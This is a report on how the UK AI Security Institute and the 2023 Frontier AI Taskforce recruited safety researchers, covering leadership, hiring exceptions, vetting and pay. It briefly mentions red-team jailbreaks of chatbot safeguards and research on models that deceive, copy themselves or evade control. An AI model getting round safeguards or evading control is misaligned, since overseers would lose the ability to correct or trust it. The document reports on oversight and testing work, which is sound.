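# The UK AI Security Institute and the Frontier AI Taskforce as recruiters of AI safety researchers in London

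## What the Taskforce and the institute are

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the British government. Its staff test the most advanced AI models, study what harm they could do and how to prevent it, and advise ministers and allied governments on both. It works from a government building on Parliament Square in London. The institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a small team the government set up in 2023. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025.

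"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers large language models (the kind behind chatbots) released between 2022 and October 2025, the older of which are now far behind the frontier. The institute also tests some open models, whose weights anyone can download, to see how quickly abilities spread. It found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were roughly as good at hacking as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, it had measured a gap of six to ten months.

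### What the institute does

AI companies let the institute's staff use a new model before the public can. The staff measure what the model can do in areas where the consequences could be severe, such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. They also try to defeat its safeguards, the measures that should make it refuse dangerous requests. A group that does this is called a red team. A May 2026 New York Times profile, carried in The Star as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), describes a red team led by the American computer scientist Xander Davies getting past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. The team tells the company what it found, the company tries to fix it, and the institute keeps testing the model after release.

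According to the same profile, the institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 but kept it from the public, fearing that it could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The institute was the only government body outside the United States to get the model for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement.

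Besides testing, the AI Security Institute lists research on alignment (how reliably AI systems behave as intended) and control (how people could oversee a system that is somewhat misaligned). Other teams study whether models could carry out AI research by themselves, copy themselves or evade attempts to control them, and how AI might sway people's views. The institute also works on making society more resilient as AI spreads through critical sectors. It gives grants to outside researchers and publicly releases some of its tools. The best known is Inspect, a framework for running evaluations. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that several other national safety institutes have adopted it.

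The institute's advisory work is harder to see from outside, because the institute keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies. In a speech on 12 October 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, expanded this work by giving the institute a significant role in shaping technical standards. According to Muncaster's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (2026), Narayan also asked it to work with the National Cyber Security Centre and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport on ways to contain incidents involving AI agents.

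The institute is not a regulator. It has no legal power to block a release, fine a company or make one hand over a model. It depends on the companies' goodwill, which proved insufficient in late September 2026, when the White House asked the leading American laboratories to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. Testing had resumed by the time of Narayan's speech, on models including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The institute's access therefore depends on the US government as well as on the companies, most of which are based in the US. Narayan also promised amendments to a cyber security bill to deal with the reporting and review of serious AI incidents. As Muncaster describes them, they would not oblige anyone to submit a model for testing.

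Accounts differ on how far the institute's access goes. The Star reports that its researchers get no information about how companies train and create their top models, while the institute claims "privileged access to their development approaches" through close collaboration. Some companies may share more than others, but outsiders cannot check.

### From Taskforce to institute

Rishi Sunak's government announced the Taskforce in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, with £100 million in funding. A foundation model is a large, general-purpose model that developers can adapt to many uses. Markson reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* that the aim was to build the first team inside any G7 government that could evaluate the risks of frontier AI. Sunak has since recalled a Downing Street meeting that year at which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind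 said the pace of development surprised even them.

Ian Hogarth, a technology investor and early backer of Anthropic, became chair in June and sold his Anthropic stake to avoid a conflict of interest. On 7 September the team published its first progress report and became the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023). In the report, Hogarth described it as a "start-up inside government". It moved as fast as a start-up, but legally it was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), a ministry that Sunak had created earlier in 2023. DSIT's most senior civil servant answered for its spending, the usual Treasury controls applied, and appointments had to comply with the department's normal policy on conflicts of interest. Unusually, Hogarth reported jointly to the Prime Minister and the technology secretary.

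Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute at the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. It was the Taskforce, renamed and meant to last longer, and Hogarth stayed on as chair. Under a Labour government, DSIT announced on 14 February 2025 (AI Now Institute, *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, 2025) that the body would become the AI Security Institute, with more emphasis on national security and crime. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, made a written statement to Parliament ten days later.

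On 22 July 2026 the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT and divided its functions among other departments. The Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister and coordinates the rest of government, took over responsibility for the institute, as it set out in *Machinery of Government changes* (2026).

Official sources disagree about where the AI Security Institute sits in government. The one to trust is its page on GOV.UK, the government's central website, which says the institute "is part of the Cabinet Office". At the end of November 2026, the footer of the institute's own website still placed it within DSIT, which the government has scrapped. A government press release of 24 July, *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026), assigned it to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, a new unit that combines Downing Street with the core of the Cabinet Office.

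### Who leads it now

Henry de Zoete has been director since August 2026. De Zoete advised the Prime Minister on AI until July 2024 and, according to the Oxford Martin School's profile *Henry de Zoete*, led the work on both the Bletchley Park summit and the creation of the institute. Nate Burnikell became chief strategy officer at the same time. According to the official biography *Nate Burnikell*, Burnikell had been head of safety in the 2023 Taskforce and then held several posts at the institute, the last as deputy director of its research unit. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) is therefore misleading in presenting Burnikell, like de Zoete, as a new arrival. The institute's website gave both the title "Directors" when it published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* on 30 November 2026.

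They took over from Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Beaumont had been interim director since 2025 and has returned to GCHQ. Jade Leung had been both chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. Leung gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons and became vice-chair, as the Cabinet Office announced in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

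The other two senior posts are a little less certain. Hogarth was still chair in May 2026, when the New York Times published its profile. The AI Security Institute lists Geoffrey Irving as chief scientist, but the page must predate the August changes because it also lists Beaumont as interim director. The August and September appointments replaced neither Hogarth nor Irving, so both are probably still in place.

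### The other taskforce

In July 2026 the Burnham government created the AI Taskforce, which is easy to confuse with the Frontier AI Taskforce of 2023. The new body directs the government's overall AI strategy, promotes the use of AI across the public sector and looks for economic growth, while the institute remains responsible for testing frontier models. Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, chairs the new Taskforce and reports to the Prime Minister, but the Taskforce reports to the cabinet secretary and to Narayan (Markson, 2026, *Patrick Vallance to chair AI Taskforce*).

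Some of the same people have worked in both. Ollie Ilott left the Prime Minister's private office in 2023 to direct the Frontier AI Taskforce, became the institute's founding director, and was promoted in August 2025 to run AI policy at DSIT. A year later the government put Ilott in charge of the new AI Taskforce, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). Leung is the new AI Taskforce's security adviser. In the following sections, "the Taskforce" means the 2023 team.

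### London before the Taskforce

In this report, a safety researcher is someone whose main work is studying or reducing serious risks from advanced AI. A strict count might include only people who work on alignment and control, while a broader one would also include cyber security specialists, biologists who test models for dangerous knowledge, and AI policy researchers. Technical staff are the institute's research scientists and engineers. The term excludes policy, strategy and operations staff, but includes engineers who build software for the researchers and might not call themselves safety researchers. Published figures often don't separate these groups clearly. The Star reported in May 2026 that the institute had "roughly 100 employees", whereas the AI Security Institute claims more than 100 technical staff alone.

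In early 2023 the main employer of safety researchers in London was DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which had its headquarters and safety teams there. A few much smaller organisations also employed them, such as Conjecture, a start-up founded the year before, and Apollo Research, which was just starting. OpenAI had not yet opened a London office. Oxford and Cambridge, both within easy reach, had academic groups. Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe an "organic ecosystem" that emerged around the institute and the Bletchley summit, but two of their examples, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the company Faculty, are older than either. The government employed hardly any safety researchers. When Hogarth arrived in June, DSIT had roughly 1,500 civil servants and, by the count in the Frontier AI Taskforce's progress report, one researcher with three years' experience of frontier AI, who had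 paused a PhD to join in April. That count leaves out the rest of government, including GCHQ, which had AI specialists of its own. Part of the reason was pay, since companies were bidding heavily for a small number of people. But even a researcher willing to take a pay cut would have found little to work with. DSIT was only months old, and the Taskforce had to secure access to the companies' models, and computing power to study them, before its recruits could do the kind of work they had done elsewhere.

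## How the government hired researchers quickly

In June 2023, Hogarth found only one frontier AI researcher at DSIT, Nitarshan Rajkumar. Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, had recruited him. He and Hogarth started hiring for the Taskforce in July, and by February 2024 the team had become the AI Safety Institute and had taken on 23 technical researchers. In those first months it relied on personal contacts, borrowed academics and the Prime Minister's backing. It got a special legal arrangement for hiring staff only in 2024, after most of the well-known recruits had agreed to join.

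### The first recruits

The main record of who joined is the three progress reports Hogarth wrote between September 2023 and February 2024, which name few people below the top. In the first, the Frontier AI Taskforce listed only where its new researchers had worked: DeepMind, Microsoft and three American AI safety groups (Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI). Six people in more senior roles got an announcement of their own. In the third report, *AI Safety Institute*, Hogarth (2024) introduced two of them and said goodbye to two others.

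| Recruit | Announced | Came from | Terms and what followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yarin Gal | September 2023 | Oxford, where he led a machine learning group | Research director; stayed an associate professor at Oxford |
| David Krueger | September 2023 | Cambridge, where he led a group on deep learning and alignment | Helped plan the research programme before the summit; went back to academia and advocacy after six months |
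| Jade Leung | October 2023 | OpenAI, where she led work on governing artificial general intelligence | Left OpenAI to join; chief technology officer by May 2024 |
| Rumman Chowdhury | October 2023 | Humane Intelligence, which she co-founded and ran | Worked on social harms from AI; had stepped back by February 2024 |
| Geoffrey Irving | February 2024 | Google DeepMind, where he led the Scalable Alignment Team | Research director; started in April 2024 |
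| Chris Summerfield | February 2024 | Oxford, where he was professor of cognitive neuroscience | Research director for work on societal impacts |

Only Leung and Irving gave up jobs at frontier AI companies. The government recruited several of the others by asking for a smaller commitment. A professor who can keep a university post risks little by helping a government team that is ten weeks old and might not survive the next election. Hogarth did not publish how Gal divided his week between Oxford and Whitehall, or the terms of Summerfield's appointment.

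The drawback of these loose terms was that Krueger and Chowdhury had both left by the third report. Hogarth thanked them warmly and said that Chowdhury wanted to concentrate on her other projects. The AI Safety Institute was soon stricter with ordinary recruits. In a summer 2024 advert for research scientists, it asked them to work at least four days a week for at least 12 months.

Hogarth was proudest of recruiting Irving. During the first round of hiring, in July 2023, a candidate had told Hogarth and Rajkumar that they might find some good people but would probably never get someone like Irving. Irving is best known for "debate", a proposed way of aligning AI systems that are more capable than people. He had led a safety team at OpenAI and then one at DeepMind. Hogarth announced the appointment in February 2024, before Irving, the institute's most senior technical recruit, had started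 work. Irving wrote in *Reflections on AISI*, on the website naml.us, that he left DeepMind for the institute in December 2023 and officially started in April 2024, after some months of travel and mathematics.

Irving and Gal have since left these posts. In November 2026 the AI Security Institute's careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, described Irving as the former chief scientist and Gal as a former research director, so the institute's list of senior staff is out of date on Irving too.

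### What persuaded them

In its second progress report, of 30 October 2023, the Frontier AI Taskforce said its hardest challenge was persuading leading researchers to join the government. Companies' pay for machine learning researchers had "ballooned", and the companies also offered prestige and the chance to learn from the best people in the field. The Taskforce did not attract researchers with money, but Hogarth said it could "compete on mission".

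Irving gave two reasons for his move in *Why I joined AISI*. He thought that safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI itself, and that few senior researchers were working on technical questions close to policy. He had asked many people about the move, and all but one thought the institute was the better choice. He was also uneasy that safety work inside a company speeds up AI progress as well as making AI safer. This is a single case, and Irving was writing to attract more recruits, but it shows that a government job could offer a way to work on safety without helping a company build more capable models, which a higher salary elsewhere could not.

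People had to hear the offer from someone they trusted to take it seriously, and this was the main advantage of an outside chair. Hogarth knew people at the companies through his work as an investor. After a trip to the San Francisco Bay Area, he reported that AI researchers there had been urging their contacts to join, and that others had used their standing with company leaders to promote the Taskforce. A career civil servant would have struggled to get that kind of help. The advisory board probably helped too. Its members included Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, and Paul Christiano, who had run OpenAI's language model alignment team, as well as the director of GCHQ and the deputy national security adviser.

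No 10's backing also helped in practical ways. Sunak had announced that the leading companies would give the Taskforce access to their models, so Hogarth could promise recruits models to work on. The data science team at No 10 helped with computing power. Sunak also released Ilott from his own office to run the Taskforce team. Hogarth praised Ilott's ability to recruit and build teams. Civil servants had to get posts approved, contracts issued and laptops delivered, and Hogarth said that assembling them had been as important as assembling the researchers.

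Not everyone who did the work joined the staff. On a secondment, a person works for the government for a while and remains an employee of the organisation that sent them. Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang came this way from the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit they had founded, to help design tests of AI's effects on society. The Taskforce also formed partnerships with whole organisations:

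- ARC Evals, which had tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for the ability to copy themselves and adapt, worked on risks just beyond the current frontier.
- Trail of Bits, a security consultancy, took on cyber risks, under Heidy Khlaaf, who had led the safety evaluation of OpenAI's Codex model.
- Apollo Research, the young London group, studied deception and loss of human control.

There were 11 such partners by the end of October 2023 and more than 20 by February 2024. They allowed a small team to present research within months, but they also make it harder to tell how much the government had built itself. Hogarth wrote that "our research team and partners" had published hundreds of papers at top conferences, and one of the three recent examples he linked to was on the Collective Intelligence Project's website.

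The Bletchley Park summit, eight weeks away when the first report came out, gave the hiring a deadline. Hogarth used the summit to recruit, calling it a critical moment to influence AI safety. The fixed date also made it easier to ask researchers for a short commitment, such as Krueger's. According to Hogarth, the institute consolidated its team around a core research plan after the summit.

By the autumn the Taskforce was also recruiting through an online form for expressions of interest and two job adverts on LinkedIn. According to Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive*, one advert was for a senior research engineer with an excellent knowledge of training or testing current models, and the other was for a senior software engineer to build tools for the team.

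### Years of experience as a measure

Hogarth measured progress by the research team's combined years of experience in frontier AI. The total was three in June 2023, when Rajkumar was the only member. It reached 50 after 11 weeks, 150 after 18 weeks and 168 in January 2024. Hogarth called this total the institute's core performance indicator.

There is something to be said for it. A plain headcount would treat Irving and a new graduate as equal. But the total also hides a lot, as two invented teams show:

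| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Five researchers with 10 years each | Two professors with 20 years each and two engineers with 5 years each |
| Collective experience | 50 years | 50 years |
| Hours | All full-time | Professors one day a week, engineers full-time |
| Length of stay | Two years | Professors six months, engineers two years |
| Work done in two years | 10 person-years | 4.2 person-years |

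Team B does less than half as much work for the same score. Twenty-five people two years out of university would also score 50, though perhaps none of them could lead a research team. The total also grows when nobody joins. Twenty researchers together gain five years of experience in three months, which could explain more than a quarter of the rise from 150 to 168. Hogarth also did not define "frontier AI experience". Leung worked on governance at OpenAI, and it is unclear whether her years there counted.

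According to a written answer to Parliament from the same period, republished on the website Parallel Parliament, DSIT had 14 researchers in the Frontier AI Taskforce. The copy is undated, but the team used that name only from 7 September 2023 until it became the institute in early November. If the answer dates from early September, the 14 researchers had 50 years of experience between them, or about three and a half each. If it dates from the end of October, they had 150 years, or nearly 11 each. The headcount is therefore compatible with either a team of fairly junior researchers or one of veterans.

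Later figures suggest that the 150 years of experience and the 14 researchers reported in October may not have covered the same people. In January 2024, 23 researchers had 168 years of experience between them, or just over seven each. If the October figures did cover the same people, average experience fell by a third in three months. The institute may have hired junior people after the summit, or the 150 years may have included part-time advisers and secondees whom the minister did not count as DSIT's researchers. In either case, when Hogarth said in October that the research team had "tripled" in capacity, he meant that its years of experience had tripled, not necessarily its number of researchers.

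The number of people is the better measure of how fast the government hired. The number of researchers rose from one to 14 in about four months at most, and to 23 in eight, which is quick for any employer that starts with no reputation in the field. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* put the technical team at more than 30 in May 2024.

### The legal route into the civil service

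Under section 10 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, British government departments must normally select civil servants "on merit on the basis of fair and open competition". The Civil Service Commission, an independent regulator, sets the detailed rules in its Recruitment Principles. For instance, a department has to judge candidates by the criteria it advertised and keep records showing how it did so. For the most senior posts, a Commissioner chairs the competition.

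Section 12 of the Act lets the Commission "except" an appointment from this requirement if the needs of the civil service justify doing so, or if the appointment is part of a government employment initiative. The Civil Service Commission's guidance page, *Exceptions*, lists ten categories. Exception 1 covers temporary appointments, Exception 3 covers secondments, and Exception 4 covers people with highly specialist skills. A secondment counts as an exception even when the department chose the person by competition.

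Departments can make many exceptions without the Commission's approval, usually for up to two years. They need approval beforehand if the job is at pay band 2 of the senior civil service (typically a director) or above, or if its salary reaches the bottom of that band, whatever the grade. The Cabinet Office's *Practitioner Guidance on the 2023/24 Senior Civil Service Pay Framework* set that minimum at £97,000.

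This second condition was the one that affected the institute. Its 2024 advert offered research scientists between £85,000 and £135,000, and most of that range was well above what others at their grade earned. DSIT could therefore appoint a scientist at the bottom of the range on its own authority. It needed the same approval from the regulator to appoint one at the top as to appoint a director, even if the scientist would manage nobody. This made delays more likely for better candidates.

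The Taskforce's first recruits presumably came in by these ordinary routes. The institute was certainly using exceptions by the summer of 2024. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request counted 16 appointments by exception in July and August, up to the date of the reply, and said that many of the department's recent ones were technical staff for the institute. The institute's advert from that summer is labelled "Temporary (not fair and open)", which is a legal category. The institute still advertised the job publicly and put candidates through some or all of these stages: a coding test to finish within 72 hours, a first interview, a take-home technical task, an interview about that task and up to two more interviews. But it assessed people as they applied, without waiting for the closing date.

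### Class approvals

According to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), the institute came to the regulator in 2024 with a problem. The people it wanted were used to companies that took them from application to first day in about a week. DSIT argued that the institute had to be set up fast to meet an urgent goal, and that it needed AI skills which nobody elsewhere in government had. The two sides worked out an arrangement called a class approval, in which the Commission agrees to a number of exceptions before anyone knows who will fill the jobs. It works as follows:

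1. The department explains why it cannot fill a group of posts by open competition.
2. The Commission allows a set number of appointments and lays down conditions. For the institute these covered the type of role and the way it chose people, including technical and behavioural interviews.
3. The department appoints people who meet the conditions without going back to the Commission about each one.
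4. It reports the details of each appointment at regular intervals, and twice a year the Commission publishes a list with names.
5. If the Commission is satisfied, it can raise the number.

The Commission first allowed the institute a small number of posts and later increased DSIT's allowance, which it called "earned autonomy". Irving similarly wrote from inside the institute that friction with the rest of government had fallen over time, because people who get results by working differently tend to get more freedom to do so.

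The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists people hired this way. (A bulk approval covers a group of people whom the department has already identified.) The list covers April to September 2025, but includes some appointments that departments reported in October. Of the 33 appointments, 15 were to the institute, all temporary and for 24 months. They include Benjamin Hilton as head of alignment and Jessica McFayden as a senior research scientist, but also software engineers, a technical programme manager and a chief information security officer. The list leaves out anyone paid below the threshold and anyone whose name the Commission had to withhold, so the institute probably made more than 15 exceptional appointments in that half-year.

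The other 18 appointments were all secondments. The Competition and Markets Authority borrowed 12 lawyers, the Foreign Office four academics, the Department for Education a school improvement adviser and DSIT a digital specialist. Of the bodies on the list, only the institute used an advance approval to hire its own staff from outside.

Without such an approval, the Civil Service Commission considers people one at a time. Its monthly list for October 2025, *Exceptions at and above Pay Band 2* (2025), has eight entries for DSIT, including an AI and robotics adviser and an expert on AI for science. All eight were secondments that the Commission had approved individually, and none was for the institute.

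The Commission has since extended class approvals to other bodies. It issued ten in the year to March 2025 (Civil Service Commission, 2025). One let the Ministry of Defence bring Australians into its nuclear submarine programme for up to five years each. Another let the Central Digital and Data Office hire digital specialists from outside government on salaries above the threshold.

It is hard to say how much time the institute saved. The week mentioned by the Commission is what candidates expect from companies, and there seems to be no public figure for the institute itself. Its selection process can't often be that short. In November 2026 it consisted of a CV and a short written statement, one or two skills assessments, and two to four interviews, one of them with the leadership, followed by background checks. In a statement for the Commission's article, Leung credited the arrangement with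 enabling the institute to compete for people wanted by employers all over the world. That is believable, since a class approval removes a step that would otherwise come just when a candidate has another offer. But neither Leung nor the Commission gave hiring times from before and after the arrangement began. The arrangement also cannot explain how the Taskforce found its researchers in 2023, whatever it did for later growth.

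### Nationality and vetting

Class approvals do not remove two other obstacles, which matter most for people from abroad.

The civil service restricts many of its jobs by nationality. The institute's 2024 advert was open to British and Irish citizens, Commonwealth citizens with the right to work in the UK, most Europeans who had settled status or had applied for it, and some smaller groups. Americans with no other passport did not qualify, which was a difficulty because the institute wanted to hire people from OpenAI and Anthropic. It told ineligible candidates to apply anyway, because it might be able to bring them in on secondment from their current employer or a third organisation, which would formally employ them.

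According to its careers page, the institute can now hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas. Policy and operations staff must still meet the normal civil service rules, so it is harder for an American policy analyst to join than for an American researcher.

Security vetting is harder to get around, because it depends on how long someone has lived in Britain. Everybody needs a criminal record check and the basic identity and background check that all government staff go through. In *Expression of Interest*, an August 2026 advert for researchers working on the control of AI agents, the AI Security Institute also stated a strong preference for people who could pass a counter-terrorist check. That check and the next level, security clearance, usually require at least two years of recent UK residence. Developed vetting, for the most sensitive work, usually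 requires ten.

Some of the institute's jobs require only the basic check. But the class approval appointments of 2025 also lasted two years, so someone who moved from California to take one could finish the contract before becoming eligible for even the counter-terrorist check. The institute can hire such a person, but it may have to keep them away from classified material, and so from some of the work that only a government can do.

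### Exceptions and appointment on merit

Parliament wrote open competition into law to stop ministers and officials from giving jobs to their friends. Every exception weakens that protection a little, even when the person appointed is excellent, since nobody can know who else might have applied.

The objection was topical when the institute approached the Commission. After the general election of July 2024, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) appointed Emily Middleton to one of its most senior posts, director general for its new digital centre. DSIT later confirmed that it held the Commission's approval letter for a temporary appointment under Exception 1, the same category the institute uses. In another *Response* to a request for information, DSIT listed Middleton in the same table as a member of the institute's technical staff.

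Public interest in appointments like this led the regulator, the Civil Service Commission, to look at how departments used their own powers. Its *Review into appointments by exception delegated to departments* (2024) found 550 exceptions across government in July and August 2024, about half the number expected from the year before. The Commission was largely satisfied with how departments had approved them, but a few departments had given little justification or had asked for the full two years without explaining why they could not hold a competition sooner. It made six recommendations, mainly about better forms, better records and more challenge from senior staff. The Commission's *Appointments by exception delegated to departments* (2026) reports that by March 2026, 52 per cent of departments had carried them out fully and the rest in part.

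This is only limited reassurance about the institute, because the review covered the exceptions that departments make by themselves and not the better-paid appointments that need the Commission's approval. The Commission is the safeguard for those appointments. In the year to March 2025, it considered 461 requests of all kinds and turned down eight. It approved all 126 requests for new appointments at or above the pay threshold, 12 of them only in part. Departments may rarely submit weak cases, but the figures would look much the same if the Commission were too lenient.

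In the 2026 article on the institute, Kate Owen, the Commission's chief executive, replied to the general worry by saying that the Commission had helped the institute "not by lowering standards, but by applying the Recruitment Principles with judgement". This is persuasive as far as ability goes, because a candidate who has passed a coding test, a technical task and several interviews has shown more relevant skill than many open competitions would demand. The names and job titles are also public, so outsiders can look for favouritism.

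The reply is weaker on openness. AI safety is a small field where many people know each other, and the Taskforce found some of its first recruits through friends of friends. Some came from the companies whose models they would test. The Taskforce applied DSIT's normal rules on conflicts of interest and on the jobs people may take after leaving, and public adverts later widened the pool of candidates. But the Commission's list does not show which of the 15 jobs from 2025 the institute had advertised, or how many people applied.

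DSIT's argument also does not entirely fit the exception it used. It stressed rare skills, which are the grounds for Exception 4, but it hired under Exception 1, which is meant for urgent or short-term work and requires no special skill. The Commission's review recommended that departments fill such posts through full competition as soon as possible. In 2023 the Taskforce's work was clearly urgent and might well have been short-lived. By late 2025 the institute was two years old and the government meant it to last, yet it was still hiring software engineers as temporary staff. Some of the institute's workers described their time there to The Star as a "tour of duty", but for people on these contracts the length of stay is also limited by law.

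The first of the 24-month appointments on the 2025 list should end around spring 2027. To keep those people, the government will have to ask the Commission for an extension, let them compete for their jobs, or make them permanent through a process the Commission has approved. The Cabinet Office is now responsible for this. When the Commission audited recruitment across government in 2024–25, it rated DSIT "fair" and the Cabinet Office "needs improvement".

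## What the institute pays and what else it offers

Many of the people on these two-year contracts could probably earn more elsewhere. In 2026 the institute offered most technical recruits between £65,000 and £145,000 a year. That is roughly twice what civil servants of similar rank earn, but far less than an AI company might pay the best recruits.

### How technical pay is built

Researchers and engineers receive a base salary that follows civil service grades, plus a "technical talent allowance" that brings their total pay closer to the market. According to the AI Security Institute's careers page, the allowance is part of normal pay and staff can spend it however they like.

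The institute has had this arrangement since it was founded. The Stack's *Britain wants Talent* reported in November 2023 that the government was using allowances to get round its centrally controlled salary bands. The government also has a pay framework for digital, data and technology staff, but the institute's technical jobs fall outside that too, on the grounds that they need deep expertise in frontier AI safety.

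The five levels are numbered 3 to 7. In the table, the 2025 figures come from the institute's *Research Engineer* advert, and the 2026 figures come from its *Misuse Red Team* advert, which closed on 30 September.

| Level | Total pay, both years | Base, 2025 | Allowance, 2025 | Base, 2026 | Allowance, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £35,720 | £29,280–£39,280 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 |
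| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £42,495 | £42,505–£52,505 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £55,805 | £49,195–£59,195 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £68,770 | £56,230–£66,230 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £68,770 | £76,230 | £74,605 | £70,395 |

Base salaries rose by 8 to 12 per cent from one table to the next, and allowances fell by the same amount in pounds. A new recruit in September 2026 therefore got the same total as one in 2025. Levels 6 and 7 have the same base salary, so their pay differs only in the allowance.

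### The pension

The pension did improve, because the institute contributes 28.97 per cent of the base salary only, and the base has risen. For someone at level 7, the contribution was about £19,900 a year on the 2025 base and is about £21,600 on the current one. It would be about £42,000 if it were paid on the whole £145,000.

One AI Security Institute advert, *Research Scientist, AISI* (April 2026), suggests that the more generous rule applies. It lists an employer's contribution of £24,624 on a salary of £85,000, which is 28.97 per cent of the full amount. On the base salary alone, the contribution would have been £12,311.

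The larger figure is almost certainly a mistake. DSIT used the same sentence in its adverts for many kinds of jobs, filling in the lowest salary on offer and 28.97 per cent of it. This gives the right contribution for a job with no allowance, such as a strategy lead at the AI Security Institute on £54,415, with a contribution of £15,764, but overstates it when half the salary is allowance. The AI Security Institute (2026) stated the base-only rule in a May advert for an engineer, and repeated it in the September advert and on its careers page in November. The rule also seems to have applied from the beginning, since The Stack found a 2023 job with a base of £54,710, a total of at least £105,000 and a pension contribution of "over £14,000", which is about 26 per cent of the base but only 13 per cent of the total.

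So the pension contribution is currently calculated on base salary only, and a candidate who relied on the April advert would have expected twice the real amount. It is still a good pension by private-sector standards. It is a defined benefit scheme, which pays a retirement income based on salary and length of service, regardless of how investments perform, though someone who stays for two years earns only two years' worth.

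### Pay since 2023

In November 2023 the institute was offering £85,000 to £135,000. Levels 4 to 6 cover exactly the same range today, so their pay has not changed in cash terms for almost three years. The full range now also extends down to level 3, for more junior people, and up to level 7, which an April 2025 advert on the job site Jobijoba already included at £145,000.

If inflation has been 3 per cent a year for three years, the 2023 range would be equivalent to about £93,000 to £147,500 today. In real terms, level 7 would then pay slightly less than the top of the range did in 2023, and someone at the top of level 6 would earn about 8 per cent less than their predecessor did.

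### Other public employers

DSIT's ordinary salary scales, published in December 2024, ran from £27,380 at the bottom of the executive officer grade, a junior one, to £79,440 at the top of Grade 6, the last grade before the senior civil service. The Grade 6 minimum of £67,250 was unchanged in DSIT's October 2025 list. The institute's level 6 and 7 researchers had a base salary just above that minimum, so they are probably Grade 6 for civil service purposes. At £145,000, a level 7 researcher earns over 80 per cent more than the £79,440 maximum.

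The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, is a closer comparison, because it hires machine learning researchers in London and is not a company. In autumn 2026 it advertised for a Distinguished Scientist in Sovereign Language Modelling, research associates in AI for space and a research engineer in cyber defence.

| Post | Salary | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Turing research engineer | £45,505–£51,241 | September 2026 |
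| Turing research associate | £46,415–£52,494 | November 2026 |
| Turing senior research associate | £57,000–£59,000 | November 2026 |
| AISI level 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | September 2026 |
| Turing distinguished scientist | £96,000–£115,000 | October 2026 |
| AISI level 7 | £145,000 | September 2026 |

The lowest-paid technical recruit at AISI earns more than a senior research associate at the Turing. The Turing's distinguished scientist, who has to lead a team and have an international reputation, would earn about as much as someone at level 4 or 5 at AISI. Without the allowance, AISI's level 3 base salary of £39,850 is lower than any of the Turing salaries. The allowance narrows the gap with companies, and without it AISI would struggle to compete even with other public research bodies.

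### AI companies

AI companies' pay in London is harder to establish. The Stack found in November 2023 that recent adverts from OpenAI and DeepMind described pay only as "competitive". The article also mentioned salaries of over $1 million at OpenAI, but that figure came from a 2018 New York Times report, years before the company had a London office.

The most recent figure comes from The Star, which reported in May 2026 that many of the institute's staff had turned down "multimillion-dollar pay packages" at AI companies. A package of $2 million would be about ten times the institute's top technical salary, which was worth about $195,000 at the time. But The Star does not say who these people were, how many there were, or how many years the packages covered. Such packages often consist largely of shares, whose value can change a great deal before an employee can sell them. The claim is plausible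 for a few senior researchers, but a company is unlikely to have offered millions to somebody who then joined the institute at level 3, so the report is little guide to what other staff could earn elsewhere.

### The leaders' pay

The £145,000 limit does not apply to senior leaders. In June 2026 the government looked for two people to run the institute as equals and share responsibility for about 200 staff. The AI Security Institute's *Chief Research Officer* advert offered £230,000 to £240,000 for the person in charge of the science. The institute's *Director AISI* advert offered £100,000 to £162,500 for the person in charge of policy, national security and operations. The Chief Research Officer would earn at least £67,500 more than the Director.

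The likely reason is that a good director could come from elsewhere in government, while the chief research officer needed a substantial record of original research in frontier AI, which companies also pay for. The salary was unusually high for government. The head of the armed forces earned between £230,000 and £234,999, according to the official list *Salaries of senior public officials in post as at 30 September 2025* (2026). The new officer would also have earned far more than the people above them. DSIT offered £174,000 for the director general who would oversee the institute, according to Civil Service World's *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG*, and an undated DSIT staff list put the permanent secretary, the department's most senior civil servant, at £180,000 to £184,999.

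It is unclear whether anyone accepted the job on these terms. Neither de Zoete nor Burnikell, who took over in August, is a machine learning researcher. In October the AI Security Institute was inviting expressions of interest from possible research directors.

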